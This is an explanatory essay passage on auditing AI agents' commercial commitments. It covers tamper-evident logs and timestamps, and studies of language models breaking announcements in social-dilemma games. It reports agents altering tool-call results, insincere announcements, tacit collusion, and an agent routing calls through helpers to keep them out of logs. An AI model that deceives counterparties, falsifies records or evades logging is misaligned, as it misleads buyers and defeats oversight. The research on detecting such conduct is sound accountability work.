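H is the function that computes the hash. If the supplier removes entry 2, h₃ changes. The supplier could recompute every later hash to hide this, but the new h₃ wouldn't match the old one if the supplier had already signed a copy of it for the buyer. The chain can't recover the missing entry, though, or reveal that an entry was never written.

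Hua and colleagues use a similar method. After every record, their software signs the number of records so far and a hash of all of them, and sends both to the user. It also posts the signed count and hash to a blockchain at intervals, which protects users who don't keep their copies. When a user alleges a breach, the agent's provider has three days to produce a log that matches. If it can't, the user receives the payout as if the breach had been proven, so the provider gains nothing by losing an incriminating log. The user must post a bond and loses it if the claim fails, which discourages people from filing claims just to see whether the provider still has its records.

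Neither A2A nor MCP defines a protected log, as Kang and Diponegoro found, so the companies would have to add one.

Timestamps also need outside evidence, because they are only as reliable as whoever writes them. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample extension that adds timestamps to messages. The buyer paid at 10:07, but a supplier that regretted its offer could write a withdrawal afterwards and date it 10:05. If the supplier had to have an independent time service sign each entry's hash, the signature would prove that the entry existed by a certain time. To prove that an entry wasn't written before its stated time, the writer can include the hash of a message that has just arrived, because nobody could have known that hash earlier.

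Evidence that an agent delivered what it owed should come from someone else. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. A supplier's log that contains "delivered: true" is weak evidence if the supplier's agent could have written it.

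Unrecorded conversations are the hardest problem on the list. If only one side leaves a message out, the auditor can find it by comparing the two logs. If both sides do, the auditor has to look for the message's effects, such as a payment with no order or a release from c-1 that the buyer granted for no apparent reason. Hua and colleagues' system doesn't cover work that an agent passes to other agents without the logging software, so an agent could use a helper to make calls it wants to keep out of the log.

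*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated firms run by language models that decide how much of several products to make. Earlier research had found that such firms can divide the market between them without exchanging messages, so a search of their messages might have found nothing. The study's monitoring program used public market outcomes instead.

### Announcements that the models didn't write

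Two studies from 2026 compared what language models announced with what they did. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models in six games. In a typical one, the Diner's Dilemma, everyone orders a cheap or an expensive dish and the group splits the bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all of them would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

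The researchers told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked it to choose its actual action. They tested every possible combination of announcements in groups of three to five players. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

"Promise" is a strong word for these announcements, because the researchers assigned them so that every model would face the same choices. They argued that a model that breaks an assigned announcement would probably break its own too. They may be right, but an agent has less reason to keep a commitment it didn't choose. The announcements were also non-binding, and the prompt told each model to maximise its own outcome.

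Covering every combination also includes announcements that no sensible agent would keep. Suppose three fishermen announce catches that add up to ten, and the lake collapses if they take more than nine. A fisherman who takes one fish fewer than he announced breaks his word but prevents the collapse. Models deviated 72.9% of the time when doing so could help the model without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could help the model at the group's expense. The second rate is more worrying, but it can't be seen in the 56.6% average.

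Another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations behind 20,428 broken announcements and scored them for awareness. The lowest score meant that the explanation didn't mention the announcement, and the highest meant that it reasoned strategically, for instance about the choice being private. For most models, most scores were low. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the announcement without mentioning it, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure unspoken reasoning. Still, an auditor could catch all of these cases by comparing the announcement with the action, but would miss most of them by searching agents' explanations for words like "lie" or "betray".

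### Ten rounds with announcements of their own

The second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), let the models choose their own words. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Each agent then saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5. The agents read their own ratings before the next round.

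The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of game and model. When all five agents used the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

| Game | The tension in it | GPT-5.2, first and last round | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | everyone shares the cost of an expensive dish | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| El Farol Bar | the bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
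| Tragedy of the Commons | the lake collapses if the group overfishes | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | one player must bear a cost for the rest | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| Public Goods | a player can share the pool without paying in | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Weakest Link | the least effort sets everyone's reward | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

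Averaged over the 18 groups, the rate fell from 70% in the first round to 44% in the last, but the groups differed widely. The rate fell by more than 20 points in eight groups, rose by 23 in one, and moved by 15 points or less in the other nine. Seeing the results may have caused the improvements, but the study had no comparison group that played ten rounds without seeing them. The researchers also caution that some of the change could come from how the models react to the prompt, and they ask readers not to treat the rates as estimates for deployed agents.

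More honest announcements didn't always mean better behaviour. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents began by announcing cheap dishes and ordering expensive ones. Later they mostly kept their word, but their average payoff stayed at 2.00, which is what everyone gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2's agents ended up announcing truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude's agents became more honest and behaved better in that game, and their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50.

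Groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents behaved similarly in the Diner's Dilemma. According to Shi and colleagues, about 90% of announcements were false in the first round and none were by the fourth, while every agent kept ordering the expensive dish. The agents' trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. False announcements can't have stopped by the fourth round in every mixed group, though. Where one Claude agent announced first among four GPT agents, the paper reports average false-announcement rates of 44% and 66% over the ten rounds, too high if announcements stayed truthful from the fourth round on.

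Llama did badly in mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would order it, as if their announcements were commitments, but the Claude agents did not treat announcements as binding. A performative is meant to prevent this misunderstanding. The researchers suggest testing whether explicit instructions about what announcements mean would close the gap, but nobody has reported the result yet.

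### How many broken promises are enough?

These studies could compare thousands of announcements with actions. A buyer may have ten orders to go on. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an honest supplier misses 5% of its deadlines through bad luck and a deceptive one misses 50%. The probability of exactly k breaches in ten orders, for a supplier that misses each deadline with probability p, is:

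(10 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

For three breaches, this gives 120 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁷, or about 1.05%, for the honest supplier and 120 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 11.7%, for the deceptive one. Three breaches are therefore about 11 times as likely if the supplier is deceptive. To turn that ratio into a probability, the buyer also needs to know how common deceptive suppliers are. The last column assumes that one supplier in 20 is deceptive:

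| Breaches in ten orders | Probability if honest | Probability if deceptive | The evidence favours | Chance that this supplier is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 0.1% | honesty, 613 to 1 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 1.0% | honesty, 32 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 4.4% | honesty, 1.7 to 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 11.7% | deception, 11 to 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 20.5% | deception, 213 to 1 | 92% |

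One breach in ten orders is normal for an honest supplier. Even after three breaches in ten, the supplier is more likely to be honest than not, because deceptive suppliers are rare. A fourth breach makes deception more likely. If a supplier's first order is late, that is ten times as likely to happen with a deceptive supplier as with an honest one, but there is still about a 66% chance that the supplier is honest. The buyer should be careful with the next order and shouldn't conclude much else.

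The calculation assumes that each delay is independent. If a port strike holds up three orders in the same week, the auditor should count them as closer to one delay than three. The formula also leaves out order size, so a supplier could deliver nine small orders on time and disappear with the payment for a large one.

A deceptive supplier can also start again under a new name. If it does so after every breach, each name will last two orders on average, and its current name will never have a breach on record. The buyer can require ten clean orders before it pays in advance. Only one in 1,024 of the deceptive supplier's names would get that far, but 40% of honest suppliers would fail the same test, and every honest newcomer would start without a record.

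Attaching records to registered companies, as c-1 does, helps because setting up a company takes more trouble than setting up an agent. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agents' identity and reputation, lets others publish signed scores about an agent, so a supplier could arrange for its friends to publish good ones. A count of breaches backed by delivery scans would be harder to fake, although friends could also place sham orders.

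### Agents could promise less

An agent that knows about the audit might stop making firm promises. The supplier could write "we aim for the 18th" every time, or promise 31 December for everything, and its breach rate would drop to nearly zero. The Claude and GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma did something similar when they learned to announce truthfully that they wouldn't cooperate.

This is still an improvement for a buyer, who can see from the records that one supplier commits to two weeks and another only "aims" for two weeks, and can pay more for the firm date. A supplier that pads its deadlines loses orders to one that doesn't. This depends on the buyer having a choice of suppliers, which the agents in the games didn't have. If only one company makes TS-4 sensors, the audit will accurately record its vague promises, but the buyer can't order from anyone else.

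Auditors should therefore report how often a supplier commits, how much time it allows itself, and how often it breaks its commitments. Some padding in deadlines is honest. If a supplier usually needs ten days and promises fourteen, its customers can plan better.

### True records can mislead

The claims in the ledger could all be true and still give a false impression. The supplier might record that the TS-4 works up to 125 °C but leave out that its accuracy drops above 90 °C. Or it might state that 98% of its deliveries arrive on time without saying that it counts only domestic deliveries.

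A typed record helps a little here, because a schema can have a field for accuracy at high temperature, and an empty field may prompt the buyer to ask. The supplier then has to answer, decline or lie, and each of these leaves a record. But if the engineers who wrote the schema never thought of accuracy at 90 °C, the buyer gets no hint from the ledger, and someone who has used such sensors before would help more than an auditor.

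### A broken promise isn't always a lie

The July study gives some idea of how often agents act against sincere announcements or carry out insincere ones, because the researchers could read the agents' private plans. In the Tragedy of the Commons, GPT-5.2's agents announced what they privately planned to do and then did something else in 34% of cases. In the El Farol game, 22% of the Claude agents' choices followed an announcement that the agent hadn't planned to carry out but then did. An auditor who counted breaches would blame the GPT-5.2 agents and miss the Claude agents' insincere announcements.

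Shi and colleagues conclude that most broken announcements were planned. In several conditions with very high break rates, the private plan already contained the deviation more than 90% of the time. But in their own breakdown, fewer than half of the deviations were planned in four of the 17 groups that broke any announcements. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share was 4.5%. The models also wrote these plans on request, and the researchers note that the plans may not reflect the computation that led to the action.

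A breach isn't always harmful. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama groups broke 98.4% of their announcements and had the best results of any model, because they announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones. GPT-5.2's groups broke 96.7%, but they announced cheap dishes and then ordered expensive ones. An audit that reported only the two percentages would make the two models look alike.

So the auditor should report that the supplier broke a commitment, without claiming that it lied. That is enough for most of the buyer's decisions, since a supplier that is always late through incompetence is no better to order from than one that lies about its dates. Intent matters more when somebody wants to punish the supplier or shut down its agent. The investigator would then need the agent's instructions and internal logs, ideally under an agreement the companies signed before the dispute.

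### Logs contain business secrets

A buyer with a complete log of the supplier's year would learn what other customers pay, how much stock the supplier holds and which deadlines it struggles to meet. In Hua and colleagues' design, the log stays with the agent's provider, only hashes are published, and an independent verifier sees the contents when a user makes a claim. The verifier reports only whether the agent broke the promise. An accounting firm could play the same role for a buyer and supplier.

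Hashes still reveal some information. The checkpoints that Hua and colleagues put on a public blockchain include the number of records in each session, so a competitor could estimate how busy the agent is. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention a related problem from earlier research, in which individually harmless pieces of information reveal something confidential when combined. For example, a supplier's delivery dates to five customers might together show that the supplier is running out of parts.

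Secrecy also limits what the audit can catch, because somebody has to see both buyers' records to notice that the supplier promised the same 250 sensors twice. The companies can let one trusted auditor see everything, or they can accept that such cases will go unnoticed. With cryptography, the supplier could prove that its open promises don't exceed its stock without revealing either number, but it could still lie about the stock.

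### Records need consequences

Would a record change anything if nobody acted on it? Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several arrangements in four games of the same general type as the Diner's Dilemma. Six language models played with and against each other. On the scale below, 0% means that everybody acted selfishly and 100% that everybody cooperated:

| What the players had | Average result |
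|---|---|
| nothing extra | 7% |
| a record of the partner's recent games, and of those partners' games in turn | 23% |
| a record of the partner's recent games only | 32% |
| repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| a mediator that could act for them | 70% |
| enforceable contracts with payments | 80% |

The records helped, but much less than contracts did. Adding more history made the result slightly worse, perhaps because the models handled the extra information badly. The players also met a new partner every round, which is harder than ordering repeatedly from the same supplier.

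In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to cross a board of coloured squares, and each needed chips that the other held. Agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to. On average, they failed to honour 32% of these promises. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some failures happened because the agent had run out of chips.

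The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a model turned the agreed terms into JSON, both agents approved it, and software transferred the chips automatically. In another, the contract stayed in prose, and a model read the whole negotiation at every turn to decide what the contract covered. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the JSON contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the prose contract.

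Surprisingly, an enforced agreement in prose did worse than no agreement. Prose and JSON contracts covered about the same number of squares, and neither covered enough on average. Agents with a JSON contract traded for the rest, while agents with a prose contract proposed fewer than half as many trades and usually gave the contract as their reason for refusing one. Most of the models played each board only once, so the exact percentages could shift, but the result fits the case for writing terms in fields.

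Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations of a market under each of three conditions. With no rule against collusion, half of the simulations ended in severe collusion. Telling the agents in their prompt not to collude, without any penalty for colluding, produced no reliable improvement. When a separate program detected signs of collusion and imposed sanctions, the share fell to 5.6%. That program also kept a log that nobody could alter, but the researchers didn't test the log without the sanctions, so the log may have contributed very little.

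Besides financial penalties, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists taking away an agent's tools or communication channels and excluding it from the network, with harsher measures for repeat offenders. The paper is about collusion, but a marketplace could escalate in the same way against a supplier that keeps missing deadlines. It might first require delivery before payment, and later remove the supplier's listing.

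A financial penalty has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the price of a TS-4 rises from 15 to 18 euros before the 18th, the supplier could return the buyer's 3,000 euros, sell the 200 sensors elsewhere and gain 600 euros. The 300-euro refund for lateness in the earlier example wouldn't deter it. If an audit proves four out of five breaches, roughly the detection rate that Hua and colleagues reached with structured records, the penalty has to exceed 750 euros for the supplier to lose on average by cheating. At their false-positive rate of about 7%, an honest supplier would then pay an average of about 55 euros per order for breaches it didn't commit, and would probably add that to the price.
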